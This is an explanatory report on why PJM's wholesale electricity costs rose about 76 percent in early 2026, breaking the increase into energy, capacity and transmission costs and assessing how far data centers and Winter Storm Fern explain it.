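# The 76 percent rise in PJM wholesale power prices in early 2026 and the role of data centers

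## What is PJM, and what makes up its wholesale price?

PJM Interconnection (PJM) is the non-profit company that runs the high-voltage power grid and the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 US states and Washington, D.C., a region of more than 67 million people. Wholesale power is electricity that power plants sell to utilities and other companies, which resell it to homes and businesses. In the first quarter of 2026, the total cost of wholesale power in the region averaged $136.53 per megawatt-hour, up 75.5 percent from $77.78 a year earlier. These figures come from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026), a May press release from the independent firm that reports on competition in PJM's markets. Much of the news coverage blamed data centers, the buildings full of computers that run cloud services and artificial intelligence.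 Whether data centers deserve the blame depends a good deal on what makes up the $136.53, which combines several costs that rise and fall for different reasons.

### Who does what

The name PJM comes from Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, which formed its original core. The region now runs west to Illinois and south to North Carolina. For decades PJM was a power pool, an arrangement through which neighboring utilities shared power. In 2002 it became the country's first fully functioning regional transmission organization, a body that operates the grid on behalf of many owners. This history comes from *What is PJM and what does it do?*, a guide by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. FERC compares PJM's control room to an air traffic control station. The operators watch the whole system and direct the flow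 of power, but other companies own the equipment.

PJM owns no power lines or power plants. Generators, the companies that own the plants, sell electricity into PJM's market. Utilities own the high-voltage transmission lines and give PJM control of them in return for regulated payments. Local utilities and other resellers buy the wholesale power, which reaches customers over the local utility's lower-voltage distribution lines. An affiliate, PJM Settlement, handles the billing, according to PJM's *Who We Are*. PJM's own fees made up 61 cents of the $136.53.

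PJM had 1,111 members at the end of 2025, and they strongly influence its rules. They vote in five groups (generation owners, other suppliers, transmission owners, electric distributors and end-use customers). Each group has a fifth of the vote, and a proposal needs two thirds to pass the senior committees. PJM's ten-member board can also send rule changes to FERC, which decides whether they take effect. State utility commissions attend meetings but can't vote. A state that objects to a PJM rule can complain to FERC, as Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania did in December 2024 over the maximum price in the auctions where PJM pays plants to be available.

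FERC requires PJM to have a market monitor, and since 2008 that has been Monitoring Analytics, a firm led by Joseph Bowring. According to its *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), the firm is independent of PJM's management and board and of the companies that trade in PJM's markets, although PJM's board administers the firm's contract. Its staff review generators' offers, look for sellers with enough market power to push up prices, and recommend rule changes. They cannot punish violations themselves, so they refer them to FERC, which has enforcement powers.

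Nearly every cost figure in the debate over data centers originates with Monitoring Analytics. PJM (2026) told its members in April that the firm now has sole responsibility for calculating and publishing the wholesale cost. The firm also takes part in the policy debate. In its *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), it argues that large data centers should bring their own new generation, and that continuing to connect them without enough supply is "not a solution of any kind." Anyone can redo the bookkeeping in its cost tables, so its position is no reason to distrust them. Its estimate of how much data centers added to one part of the cost requires more judgment, because it depends on what the market would have looked like without them.

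### Megawatts and megawatt-hours

A megawatt (MW) measures how fast a customer draws electricity or a plant produces it. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount of electricity delivered by one megawatt over one hour. A data center that draws a steady 100 MW uses 2,400 MWh in a day and 876,000 MWh in a year. A second data center that draws 100 MW for half the hours and nothing for the rest uses half as many megawatt-hours, but it still needs enough plants and wires to supply 100 MW when it is running.

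Load is the industry's term for the electricity that customers draw at a given moment. PJM's load averaged 98,749 MW in the first quarter of 2026, so a steady 100 MW data center would be about a thousandth of it. In 2025, load averaged 92,568 MW but reached 156,256 MW in the highest hour. To meet such peaks, the region needs a great deal of equipment that stands idle most of the time but still has to be paid for.

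### What the $136.53 contains

Monitoring Analytics calculates the total cost of wholesale power per megawatt-hour by adding up the charges in PJM's billing systems for energy, capacity, transmission, grid services and administration, then dividing by the megawatt-hours that customers used. In the first quarter of 2026, the charges totaled $29.109 billion and customers used 213,198 gigawatt-hours (a gigawatt-hour is 1,000 megawatt-hours). The breakdown below comes from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), a presentation to PJM's members in April.

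| Component | What it pays for | $ per MWh | $ billion | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | The electricity itself | 97.56 | 20.80 | 71.5% |
| Transmission | Use of the high-voltage lines | 18.80 | 4.01 | 13.8% |
| Capacity | Commitments to be available | 17.78 | 3.79 | 13.0% |
| Grid services | Reserves, voltage support, restart after a blackout | 1.73 | 0.37 | 1.3% |
| Administration | Mainly PJM's fees | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
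| Total | | 136.53 | 29.11 | 100% |

Energy is by far the largest part of the wholesale price. Generators offer their output at a price per megawatt-hour, and PJM's software accepts the cheapest offers first until supply matches load. The last and most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. In a hypothetical example, load is 100,000 MW. Nuclear, wind and solar plants offer 40,000 MW at $15 or less, efficient gas plants offer 50,000 MW at $35, and older gas and oil plants offer the rest at $90. PJM needs some of the $90 plants, so every plant receives $90, including a nuclear plant that would have run for $15. If load were 12 percent lower, the price would be $35. A modest change in demand, or a change in the price of gas, can therefore change the price of every megawatt-hour sold in that hour.

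PJM goes through this process twice, first in a day-ahead market and then in a real-time market. The day-ahead market, where most energy is bought and sold, sets a price for each hour of the following day. The real-time market corrects for forecast errors and sets a new price every five minutes. Prices also differ by location. When a transmission line is full, cheaper power on one side cannot reach customers on the other, so PJM has to run a more expensive plant near them. This extra cost is called congestion, and it is why the industry calls the energy price the locational marginal price, or LMP.

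Gas strongly influences the energy price. Gas plants produced 42.8 percent of the region's electricity in 2025, compared with 31.0 percent for nuclear and 16.7 percent for coal, and Monitoring Analytics attributes $22.21 of that year's average energy price of $50.73 to the cost of gas. The firm also checks whether generators ask for more than their plants cost to run. It found that in early 2026 the plants that set the price mostly made offers at or near their short-run marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour, though high markups at some plants did affect prices.

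The average real-time energy price that quarter was $87.57, while the energy component in the table is $97.56. The energy component is higher mostly because it counts what buyers paid in the day-ahead market, which was $95.06 per megawatt-hour of load. It also includes $4.61 of uplift, which makes up the difference when PJM calls on a plant and the energy price does not cover its costs. Various credits to customers reduce the total slightly.

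Capacity payments exist because energy sales alone may not keep enough plants in business. A plant that runs only on the hottest and coldest days sells few megawatt-hours, yet its owner has to staff and maintain it all year. PJM therefore pays for capacity, a commitment to be available to produce power, or to cut demand, when the grid needs it. PJM pays the owner even if the plant rarely runs, but an owner who fails to deliver in an emergency can face a penalty. An auction sets the price for each delivery year (June 1 to May 31), and in principle PJM holds it three years ahead. Capacity costs therefore reflect demand forecasts, while energy costs depend on the day's weather, fuel and breakdowns.

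Capacity costs can look more changeable per megawatt-hour than they are in total. The main capacity charge rose by almost a quarter, from $16.94 per MWh in January 2026 to $20.94 in March, but multiplying each figure by the month's load gives a total of about $1.35 billion for each month. The charge per MWh rose because customers used less electricity in March, so the same bill was spread over fewer megawatt-hours.

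Transmission charges pay the owners of high-voltage lines at rates that FERC regulates, and they tend to change slowly. Grid services, which the industry calls ancillary services, include keeping plants on standby in case another fails.

The shares in the table cover only one winter quarter. For January through June 2026, Monitoring Analytics (2026) put energy at 63.5 percent of the total, transmission at 17.4 percent and capacity at 17.1 percent. Capacity's share is larger over the half year, so the winter figures alone can make it look minor.

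### What the average does not measure

The $136.53 averages three months of wholesale costs across the whole PJM region. It spreads charges over megawatt-hours even where PJM bills them on some other basis. It differs from a retail rate and from a spot price, which covers only energy at one place and time. Monitoring Analytics publishes the figure for information and warns against using it to calculate the cost of any specific market activity. A data center's owner could not expect to get the actual bill by multiplying the figure by the site's consumption. PJM's total billing is a larger sum that counts all the money passing through the settlement system. In 2025 total billing was $80.49 billion, and the total cost of wholesale power was $67.04 billion.

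People more often confuse the wholesale price with household rates, partly because $136.53 per MWh equals 13.65 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible retail price. The wholesale price excludes the local distribution network, and regulators and utilities decide how and when wholesale costs pass into customers' rates. Bloomberg blurred the difference in its headline, *AI Buildout Drives 76% Power Bill Jump on Largest US Grid* (2026). The 76 percent rise was in the average wholesale price, and it does not mean that anyone's monthly bill rose by that much. Wholesale prices do affect bills, though, and Pennsylvania House Democrats (2025) say in an explainer on PJM that the wholesale markets determine a large portion of what customers pay each month.

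### Where federal authority stops

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divided authority over electricity between the federal and state governments. *Declaration of policy; application of subchapter*, a section of the U.S. Code, gives the federal government authority over the transmission and wholesale sale of electricity in interstate commerce but, with limited exceptions, not over "any other sale of electric energy." FERC exercises this federal authority, so PJM's market rules and transmission rates need its approval.

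States hold most of the remaining authority. Their utility commissions regulate retail rates and local distribution, and in many states local governments handle siting and permits, according to NASEO, the association of state energy officials. Cities and cooperative boards set the rates of the utilities they run. FERC does not normally approve new transmission lines and has no authority over where power plants are built. It can still influence both through transmission rates, which affect how many lines get built, and wholesale market design, which affects which plants get built, according to Resources for the Future's *FERC 101*.

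Large data centers are hard to place in this scheme because they usually buy power at retail, which states regulate, but can draw as much as a small city and so affect the interstate grid and the wholesale price. According to the law firm White & Case, the US Department of Energy has argued that connecting such customers to the transmission system requires minimum federal terms, while acknowledging that FERC had historically not regulated these connections. In a December 2025 order on data centers that share a site with a power plant, FERC affirmed that states keep "exclusive authority" over retail sales, generator siting and the generation mix, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. In June 2026, FERC ordered PJM and five other grid operators to justify their lack of specific rules for large loads, which the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order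 transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* contrasted with FERC's long practice of leaving retail connections to the states.

PJM proposed cutting back power to large customers that had no matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in the fall of 2026, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

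The mismatch matters most in Northern Virginia. It lies inside PJM and has the densest cluster of data centers in the world, as Vigliarolo (2026) notes in *Datacenters slurping juice help drive 75% jump in PJM power prices*. Virginia's state and local authorities largely decide whether those data centers are built and what they pay for retail service. But their power comes from a market that also supplies Ohio and New Jersey, and their demand counts toward the capacity that PJM buys for the whole region.

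## Why did the cost of power rise 76 percent in early 2026?

Wholesale power cost $58.75 more per megawatt-hour (MWh) in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, mostly because energy costs rose by $42.90. Capacity costs added another $14.21. The increases below come from Monitoring Analytics' May press release, and the 2025 column is the 2026 cost minus the increase.

| Component | Early 2025, $ per MWh | Early 2026, $ per MWh | Rise, $ per MWh | Growth | Share of the rise |
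|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 54.66 | 97.56 | 42.90 | 78.5% | 73.0% |
| Capacity | 3.57 | 17.78 | 14.21 | 398.1% | 24.2% |
| Transmission | 17.86 | 18.80 | 0.94 | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| Grid services and administration | 1.69 | 2.39 | 0.70 | about 41% | 1.2% |
| Total | 77.78 | 136.53 | 58.75 | 75.5% | 100% |

Energy costs rose 78.5 percent from their 2025 level and accounted for 73 percent of the total increase in the cost of power. The release gives the 78.5 percent figure in a sentence that opens with "Of the $58.75 increase," so it is easy to misread as energy's share of the rise.

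Capacity had by far the largest percentage increase. In the E&E News story *Data centers drive 76% surge in PJM power prices*, Marshall (2026) reported that capacity costs "surged 398 percent," without giving dollar amounts. The percentage is large because capacity made up less than 5 percent of the wholesale price a year earlier. Energy costs did not double, but they started at $54.66 and added three times as many dollars as capacity did. The cost of regulation, a service that balances supply and demand from moment to moment, rose 218 percent in the first half of 2026 but added only 70 cents per MWh.

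The capacity charge had also risen before 2026, because a much higher capacity price took effect in June 2025. By July 2025 capacity already cost $16.30 per MWh, according to Monitoring Analytics. The comparison between early 2025 and early 2026 therefore spans that increase. The percentage falls as the 2025 period includes more months at the new price. Capacity costs were up 207.1 percent for the first half of 2026 and 138.5 percent for the first seven months, even though the cost per MWh was slightly higher in both periods than in the first quarter.

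### What pushed up the energy price

The energy side is harder to monitor because a single price per MWh reflects fuel costs, full transmission lines and how generators make their offers. Monitoring Analytics estimates how many dollars each part contributes to the real-time energy price. The average price rose by $35.37 per MWh, from $52.20 to $87.57.

That is less than the $42.90 increase in energy costs, mainly because the day-ahead market was more expensive than the real-time market in January. Day-ahead energy cost $149.09 per MWh of load, while the real-time price averaged $102.73 in peak hours (weekday daytime and evenings) and $127.59 in off-peak hours. Higher uplift, which covers plants' running costs when the market price does not, accounts for roughly another $2.30 of the difference.

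The table below compares the first quarter with the first half of the year. "Everything else" in each column is what remains after subtracting the named parts.

| Part of the real-time energy price | Change, January–March, $ per MWh | Change, January–June, $ per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel and other consumables | 14.92 | 7.26 |
| Transmission constraint penalty factors | 9.73 | 9.43 |
| Market power | 3.56 | 1.82 |
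| Emissions | 1.26 | 1.06 |
| Scarcity | 0.85 | −1.24 |
| Pre-emergency demand response | 0.18 | −1.16 |
| Administrative price cap | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| Everything else | 4.90 | 3.46 |
| Total | 35.37 | 20.79 |

Fuel was the largest part of the increase in the first quarter. A gas plant of typical efficiency burns about 8 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas to make one MWh. If gas rises by $1 per MMBtu, the plant's cost rises by about $8 per MWh, and the market price rises by the same amount whenever that plant sets it. Over the first half, gas accounted for $4.28 of the $7.26 increase in the fuel category, oil for $1.64 and coal for $0.97.

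The difference between the two columns suggests that fuel stopped pushing prices up after March. The two quarters had roughly similar load, so if fuel had added $14.92 in the winter and nothing in the spring, its contribution over the half year would have been about $7.50, close to the actual $7.26. Penalty factors, however, added about as much over six months as over three, so they must have kept raising prices well into the spring.

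A transmission constraint penalty factor is a price that PJM's rules set for overloading a power line. Normally PJM relieves a full line by running a more expensive plant near the customers, but sometimes no available plant can relieve it. Operators may then let the flow exceed the limit, and the software sets the price of reducing flow on that line at the penalty factor, which is $2,000 per MWh by default in the real-time market. Suppose each extra MWh that a town uses sends a tenth of a MWh over the overloaded line. The penalty then adds $200 to the price of every MWh in that town, even though no plant's offer was that high.

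Monitoring Analytics objects to how PJM uses these penalties. PJM often lowers a line's limit in its dispatch software, typically by 5 percent, so the penalty can apply before the line reaches its full rating. When PJM relies on a lowered limit, it applies the penalty incorrectly about 94 percent of the time, by the firm's count. The effect is largest on high-voltage lines, because their prices affect more of the region. On 500-kilovolt lines, violations rose from 1,865 in the first half of 2025 to 8,920 in the first half of 2026, counting each line separately in each pricing interval. PJM had lowered the limit in 95 percent of the 2026 violations.

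If the firm is right, part of the $9.73 came from PJM's operating practice and would not have appeared if the software had used the full line limits. But some of the amount might have remained, because a line within 5 percent of its rating is already heavily loaded and PJM could still have needed costlier plants to protect it. PJM spokesman Jeff Shields defended the prices in general terms, telling Marshall that they are "an accurate indication of the tightening supply and demand condition" in PJM's markets.

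The $3.56 per MWh labeled "market power" covers more than overcharging by generators. The half-year figures show that the category combines markups (the amount by which offers exceed or fall below a plant's costs), a 10 percent addition that PJM's rules allow on cost-based offers, and maintenance costs. The 10 percent addition rises automatically with fuel costs. In the first half, it accounted for $0.64 of the $1.82 increase, maintenance for $0.27, and markups for most of the rest. Despite the markups, Monitoring Analytics judged the energy market competitive for the quarter.

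The emissions category includes the carbon dioxide permits that plants in some PJM states have to buy. It also includes an opportunity cost. A plant allowed to run for only a limited number of hours can ask for a higher price because running now uses up hours it could sell later. This opportunity cost rose by $0.99 per MWh over the first half, more than twice the increase for carbon dioxide.

Scarcity pricing raises the energy price when PJM runs low on reserves, its standby plants. It was in effect for less than seven hours in the first quarter of 2026. PJM's operations report for January (2026) lists 22 five-minute intervals with scarcity pricing, PJM's report for February (2026) lists 38, and PJM's report for March lists 21. Overloaded lines did far more to raise the average price.

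Two smaller items also relate to emergencies. During the January storm, PJM called on customers who had agreed to cut their power use in exchange for payment, and their offer prices added 18 cents. A cap of $3,700 per MWh on the region-wide part of the energy price subtracted 3 cents. Local prices can exceed the cap because it does not apply to congestion.

The press release leaves $4.90 of the increase unexplained. Monitoring Analytics gives a fuller breakdown for the first half of the year. The largest item in its "all other" category is "market-to-market," which rose by $2.23 per MWh. This is the cost of changing the output of PJM's plants to relieve busy lines that PJM manages jointly with neighboring grids. The rest of the category includes the cost of holding back some plants' output to provide reserves, which rose by $0.48, and several technical adjustments. The winter amounts may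 differ, but the cost of relieving jointly managed lines probably explains a good part of the $4.90.

### Winter Storm Fern

Winter Storm Fern struck in late January. Cold weather raises demand for both electricity and the gas used to heat buildings, so power plants have to compete for fuel. After the storm, Monitoring Analytics asked owners of gas-fired plants for their gas purchases and sales from January 24 to 31, and 86 market participants answered. They had bought 84.8 million MMBtu and sold 4.2 million. At typical efficiency, the gas they kept could run more than 50,000 MW of plants continuously for eight days.

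The owners had arranged only about a quarter of their gas purchases before the storm. They bought 69 percent a day ahead and another 6 percent on the day itself, so most of their fuel was exposed to gas prices during the storm. The weekend made this worse, because gas traders usually sell weekend supplies as a package covering several days. Such packages made up 78 percent of the next-day purchases for Saturday, January 24, and their buyers had to commit to several days of gas before they could know how much their plants would run.

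When gas gets expensive enough, oil plants that usually stand idle become worth running. Oil-fired generation rose 43.2 percent in the first quarter from a year earlier, while gas-fired generation rose 4.2 percent. Coal and wind output fell slightly. Power is normally cheaper in off-peak hours, which cover nights and weekends, than in peak hours, but in January and February it was more expensive. In January, this was probably partly because the storm arrived on a weekend.

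Customers' total electricity use rose only slightly. Monitoring Analytics (2026) first estimated that January load was just 0.8 percent higher than in January 2025, while the total cost per MWh rose from $92.97 to $193.49 (later revised to $191.00). Average load over the whole quarter rose 3.1 percent. The 2025 baseline was not unusually low, since PJM reached a new winter peak that year, according to Monitoring Analytics.

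These figures make a sudden surge in demand an unlikely explanation for the doubling in January. Data centers could still have had a smaller effect, because monthly totals can hide higher use in the worst hours, and even a little extra load is costly if only oil plants remain to serve it.

The storm also contributed heavily to congestion costs, which rose from $503.3 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $2,015.2 million a year later. Spread over all the electricity customers used, they rose from about $2.40 to $9.50 per MWh. This increase overlaps with the effect of the penalty factors, because a penalty raises prices on the far side of an overloaded line, and most of the violations on 500-kilovolt lines in the first half of the year happened during the storm. Congestion is already part of the energy price, so adding it to the $42.90 would count it twice.

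Customers are supposed to get congestion money back. When a transmission line is full, customers on the expensive side pay more for energy than generators on the cheap side receive, and PJM collects the difference. It returns some of this money through financial rights tied to particular routes on the grid. Monitoring Analytics argues that customers should receive all of it, but they got back only 55.3 percent from June 2025 through March 2026, the first ten months of the 2025/2026 planning period. The firm puts the shortfall since 2011 at $6.8 billion and blames the design of the rights.

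Uplift payments more than doubled, from $470.7 million to $979.8 million. These payments are more common during storms, when PJM may order plants to start early or keep running so that enough power is available. In January they were $10.82 per MWh, or about $860 million, nearly 90 percent of the quarter's total. By March they had fallen to 54 cents per MWh.

Customers' total wholesale costs in January were about $7.8 billion higher than a year earlier, around 60 percent of the increase for the whole quarter. That figure includes more than three weeks before Fern, so it reflects more than the storm. Prices also rose after January. Power averaged about $103 per MWh across February and March, up roughly half from about $68 a year earlier.

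Much of the extra money went to plants that could produce power for less than the market price. Monitoring Analytics estimates what new plants of different types would earn in the energy market after running costs. Compared with the first quarter of 2025, this estimate rose 64 percent for a nuclear plant, 144 percent for an efficient gas plant, and only 10 percent for a solar plant. For a diesel unit, it was over fourteen times as high.

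### Costs after the winter

The average fell from $191.00 per MWh in January to $119.79 in February and $85.14 in March, then averaged about $90 from April to June. The monthly figures below, rounded to the nearest dollar, come from the August presentation by Monitoring Analytics. Totals include grid services and administration.

| Month in 2026 | Energy, $ per MWh | Capacity, $ per MWh | Transmission, $ per MWh | Total, $ per MWh |
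|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 155 | 16 | 17 | 191 |
| February | 82 | 17 | 18 | 120 |
| March | 40 | 21 | 21 | 85 |
| April | 44 | 22 | 23 | 91 |
| May | 45 | 22 | 22 | 92 |
| June | 50 | 20 | 19 | 92 |
| July | 87 | 18 | 17 | 124 |

The total cost of power averaged $114.50 per MWh in the first half of 2026, up 50.3 percent from $76.16 a year earlier, according to Monitoring Analytics. Removing the first quarter from those averages leaves a much smaller increase for April to June, from about $74 per MWh in 2025 to about $90 in 2026. Capacity was the main cause of the spring increase, accounting for roughly $12 of the $16, while energy accounted for only about $2.

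The balance changed again in July, when power cost $124.30, up from $95.79 in July 2025. Energy accounted for more than $24 of the $28.51 increase. Capacity added less than $2 because the higher capacity price that began in June 2025 was by then in both years' figures. Load was slightly lower than a year earlier. The average for the first seven months was $116.53, up 46.5 percent.

On November 12, Monitoring Analytics released its report on the first nine months of 2026 and again found the energy market competitive. January still affects any average over that period. Monitoring Analytics put the average for the same months of 2025 at $79.28. Even if August and September 2026 had cost the same as they did in 2025, the nine-month average for 2026 would be about $108, or 36 percent higher. A large year-to-date increase can therefore persist long after monthly costs have fallen.

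### How the press explained the rise

The May coverage focused mostly on data centers. Bloomberg reported that prices had jumped "due to rampant demand from data centers." MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Surge as Capacity Prices Spike on Data Center Demand* also mentioned electrification and tighter supplies, but its headline linked the increase to capacity. Marshall gave percentage increases for capacity and transmission but not for energy, and did not mention the storm. Vigliarolo's headline was more accurate, saying that data centers "help drive" the increase.

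The release mentions data centers only once, when Joseph Bowring says that the results of three capacity auctions were not competitive, "primarily as a result of forecast demand for data centers." Those auctions set the capacity price. He calls the energy market's results competitive, and the release attributes the higher energy price mainly to fuel and transmission penalties.

Journalists had reason to write about data centers, because the full quarterly report warns about their effect on customers and recommends that large new ones wait to connect until there is enough capacity to serve them, as Marshall reported. But much of the coverage applied an explanation for high capacity prices to the entire 75.5 percent increase. Even if data centers had caused all of the increase in capacity costs, they would account for $14.21 of the $58.75 total increase. Attributing more to them requires evidence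 that they also raised energy or transmission costs.

Later stories were more careful about this. In August, Utility Dive (2026) explained that the monitor's estimate of data center costs covers capacity and leaves out any effect on energy or transmission. MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge* noted the same limitation and reported the dollar cost of energy, capacity and transmission. But the older explanation appeared again in October, when *The AI Boom's Hidden Cost* (Duprey, 2026) claimed that the force behind a 41 percent rise in PJM's wholesale prices "has nothing to do with weather or fuel costs anymore." That claim is hard to reconcile with the first half of the year, when fuel alone accounted for 35 percent of the increase in the energy price.

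## How does PJM's capacity auction set its price?

Capacity added $14.21 per MWh to the cost of power in early 2026. The winter's weather had almost no effect on that amount because PJM had set the capacity price in a July 2024 auction, at $269.92 per megawatt-day, up from $28.92. This price is the daily payment for each megawatt that a plant commits to have available. At $269.92, the owner of a plant that PJM counts as 100 MW receives about $9.9 million over the delivery year, on top of what the plant earns by selling energy.

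### The forecast and the target

PJM first forecasts the highest load in the delivery year. Its models use past load, weather, economic growth and trends such as electric vehicles and rooftop solar. Utilities then report any large changes they expect. Most of the forecast data center load enters this way, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report from New Jersey's utility regulator. For 2028/2029, the forecast peak was 165,954 MW.

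PJM adds a reserve because plants break down and forecasts can be wrong. It aims for enough capacity that supply would fall short on only one day in ten years, on average. It simulates 40,300 years of load, weather and plant failures, and adjusts the reserve until shortages occur at that rate. The reserve margin that met the standard was 14.7 percent for 2024/2025 and 20 percent for 2028/2029. The standard dates from papers written in the 1940s. Critics object that it measures how often shortages happen but not how long they last or how many customers lose power.

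PJM needed about 199,000 MW of nameplate capacity to cover its 2028/2029 forecast plus a 20 percent margin. But it buys accredited capacity, the part of a plant's output that it counts as dependable when supply is short. Accredited capacity was about 78 percent of nameplate capacity across the region's plants, which made the target 156,013 MW, according to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). Some utilities stay out of the auction and supply their own capacity, which accounted for 10,864 MW and left 145,149 MW for PJM to buy in the auction.

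### The demand curve and the offers

Most households pay a fixed rate for electricity and have no way to tell PJM what a lower risk of blackouts is worth to them. PJM therefore draws a demand curve on their behalf. In the version PJM adopted for 2028/2029, the price stays at its maximum until supply reaches 99 percent of the target. It then falls to half the maximum at 101.5 percent and to zero at 106 percent. Earlier auctions used slightly different points. Before 2007, PJM required a fixed quantity. FERC accepted the sloped curve partly because it expected the curve to steady prices and so make new plants cheaper to finance.

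The maximum depends on the cost of new entry, which is PJM's estimate of the yearly revenue an investor would need to build a new gas turbine. For 2028/2029, PJM multiplied that cost by 1.15 and subtracted 75 percent of what the turbine would earn from selling energy and grid services. Since the 2026/2027 auction, however, a temporary price cap has cut off the top of the curve.

Owners of most existing plants have to offer them in the auction. Otherwise, an owner with several plants could hold one back to raise the price paid to the rest. PJM also caps offers from owners with market power at roughly the costs they would avoid by closing the plant, minus its expected energy earnings. The whole region failed the market power test for 2028/2029, so the caps applied to every existing plant, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The region has failed in nearly every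 auction since 2007, because PJM needs almost all the available capacity and can rarely do without its largest suppliers.

As in the energy market, PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays them all the same price. In the capacity auction, this is the price where the offers meet the demand curve. Supporters say a single price encourages owners to offer at cost. Critics say a price high enough to attract a new plant also goes to every old plant that would have stayed open for less. Paying each owner its own asking price might not save much, since owners would try to guess the highest winning offer and ask for that.

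An area can have its own price when transmission limits prevent it from importing enough capacity. In the July 2024 auction, the price was $466.35 around Baltimore and $444.26 in Dominion's territory, which is mostly in Virginia.

### Why a small shortage can triple the price

Suppose PJM needs 100,000 MW and the maximum price is $400 per megawatt-day. On the curve described above, the price is $400 at 99,000 MW, $200 at 101,500 MW and zero at 106,000 MW. Owners offer 103,750 MW at very low prices, so all of it sells and the curve sets the price at $100. If 3,500 MW of plants then retire, the remaining 100,250 MW sells for $300. The 3.4 percent drop in supply triples the price and raises PJM's total payments from $10.4 million to $30.1 million a day.

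A higher demand forecast also raises the price. If no plants retire but the target rises by 3,500 MW, the demand curve shifts to the right and the price rises to about $301.

A tripled price could not bring in more sellers as quickly as it would in many markets, because power plants take years to build and PJM held the July 2024 auction only about ten months before the delivery year. Nearly all the supply that could compete already existed, and just 21 MW of year-round capacity went unsold.

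The real figures resemble the example. Plants totaling about 4,800 MW, equal to only 3.5 percent of the capacity PJM bought, had retired or received permission to stay out of the auction since the previous one. According to *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Results*, a presentation by two PJM managers (Horger and Keech, 2024), the price would have been around $100 instead of $270 if all those plants had sold capacity.

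The surplus of capacity on offer had fallen in one step from 16,040 MW to 514 MW. Horger and Keech broke down the decline as follows, mostly using the older way of counting capacity.

| Change between the 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 auctions | Effect on surplus, MW |
|---|---|
| Retirements and permission to stay out | −5,696 |
| Higher reserve margin | −4,262 |
| Higher load forecast | −3,532 |
| New rules for counting capacity | −2,682 |
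| Other supply changes | +646 |
| Total | −15,526 |

The figures in this table can't be converted into shares of the price increase, as Horger and Keech explain. Reversing any one of the large changes alone would have cut the price sharply, and those cuts add up to far more than the $270 price. The same problem affects any estimate that removes one cause and leaves the others in place, including estimates for data centers.

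### How PJM counts a plant's capacity

Before the 2025/2026 auction, PJM rated conventional plants mainly by how often they broke down. On average, they broke down about 5 percent of the time, so a 100 MW plant counted as roughly 95 MW. This method works reasonably well if plants break down independently. But during Winter Storm Elliott in December 2022, many gas plants underperformed at the same time, just when the region needed them.

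PJM now compares each type of plant with an imaginary plant that never fails. If adding 100 MW of eight-hour batteries to the simulated grid reduces shortages as much as adding 70 MW of capacity that never fails, the batteries get a rating of 70 percent. The industry calls this rating effective load carrying capability, or ELCC.

The new rules made the same plants count for much less. Plants and other resources offered for 2025/2026 had a nameplate capacity of 169,435 MW. PJM would have counted this as 162,142 MW under the old rules but counted it as 134,078 MW under the new ones, a reduction of 28,064 MW. The target also fell, from 158,946 MW to 133,564 MW. PJM had previously allowed for simultaneous winter failures by buying a bigger reserve, and it now allowed for them by counting less of the plants' capacity. The difference between the two reductions is the 2,682 MW in the table above.

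Monitoring Analytics estimated that the change raised the auction's revenue by 49.1 percent. In its reply, PJM (2024) accepted the size of the effect but attributed it to better modeling of winter risk, which it considered necessary, rather than to the rating method. It also said the new rules caused less than 20 percent of the decline in surplus. Both percentages can be right, because 2,682 MW can change the price substantially on the steep part of the curve.

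Monitoring Analytics and PJM disagree about whether the plants deserved the lower count. Monitoring Analytics argues that failures in past storms are a poor guide to future ones, since PJM now orders plants to start earlier when it expects severe weather. PJM sees too little evidence that the problem has gone away. E3, a consulting firm that PJM hired to review the model, found it generally reasonable but suggested improvements, according to Lahvis and colleagues.

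Other rules mattered more than usual because the auction was so tight. Owners of solar, wind, hydro and batteries did not have to offer their capacity, and they kept out 1,596 MW, more than twice the 660 MW by which PJM exceeded its target. The market monitor called this withholding. PJM objected that the monitor had shown no evidence of a motive, and that some owners may have considered the risk of penalties too high. PJM removed the exemption in 2025. It also now includes in the auction, at an offer price of zero, certain plants that it pays to stay open past their planned retirement. The monitor had wanted such plants included in the 2025/2026 auction.

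Ratings continue to change from one auction to the next. The rating for demand response (customers who agree to cut their use when asked) rose from 69 to 92 percent for 2027/2028, largely because PJM required these customers to be available year-round. For 2028/2029, accredited supply on offer grew by 3,447 MW, while nameplate supply grew by only 528 MW. But higher ratings also helped raise the target, which offset much of that gain. The target rose by 3,613 MW, while the peak load forecast rose by only 1,375 MW.

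### Five auctions

The results below come from PJM. The 2024/2025 target is from its *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024). Total cost is the capacity bought multiplied by its price. Some customers pay less than these totals imply, because their suppliers own plants or have long-term contracts.

| Delivery year | Auction held | Price, $ per MW-day | Total cost, $ billion | Reserve margin | Target margin |
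|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | December 2022 | 28.92 | 2.2 | 20.4% | 14.7% |
| 2025/2026 | July 2024 | 269.92 | 14.7 | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/2027 | July 2025 | 329.17 | 16.1 | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/2028 | December 2025 | 333.44 | 16.4 | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/2029 | July 2026 | 325.00 | 16.4 | 14.7% | 20.0% |

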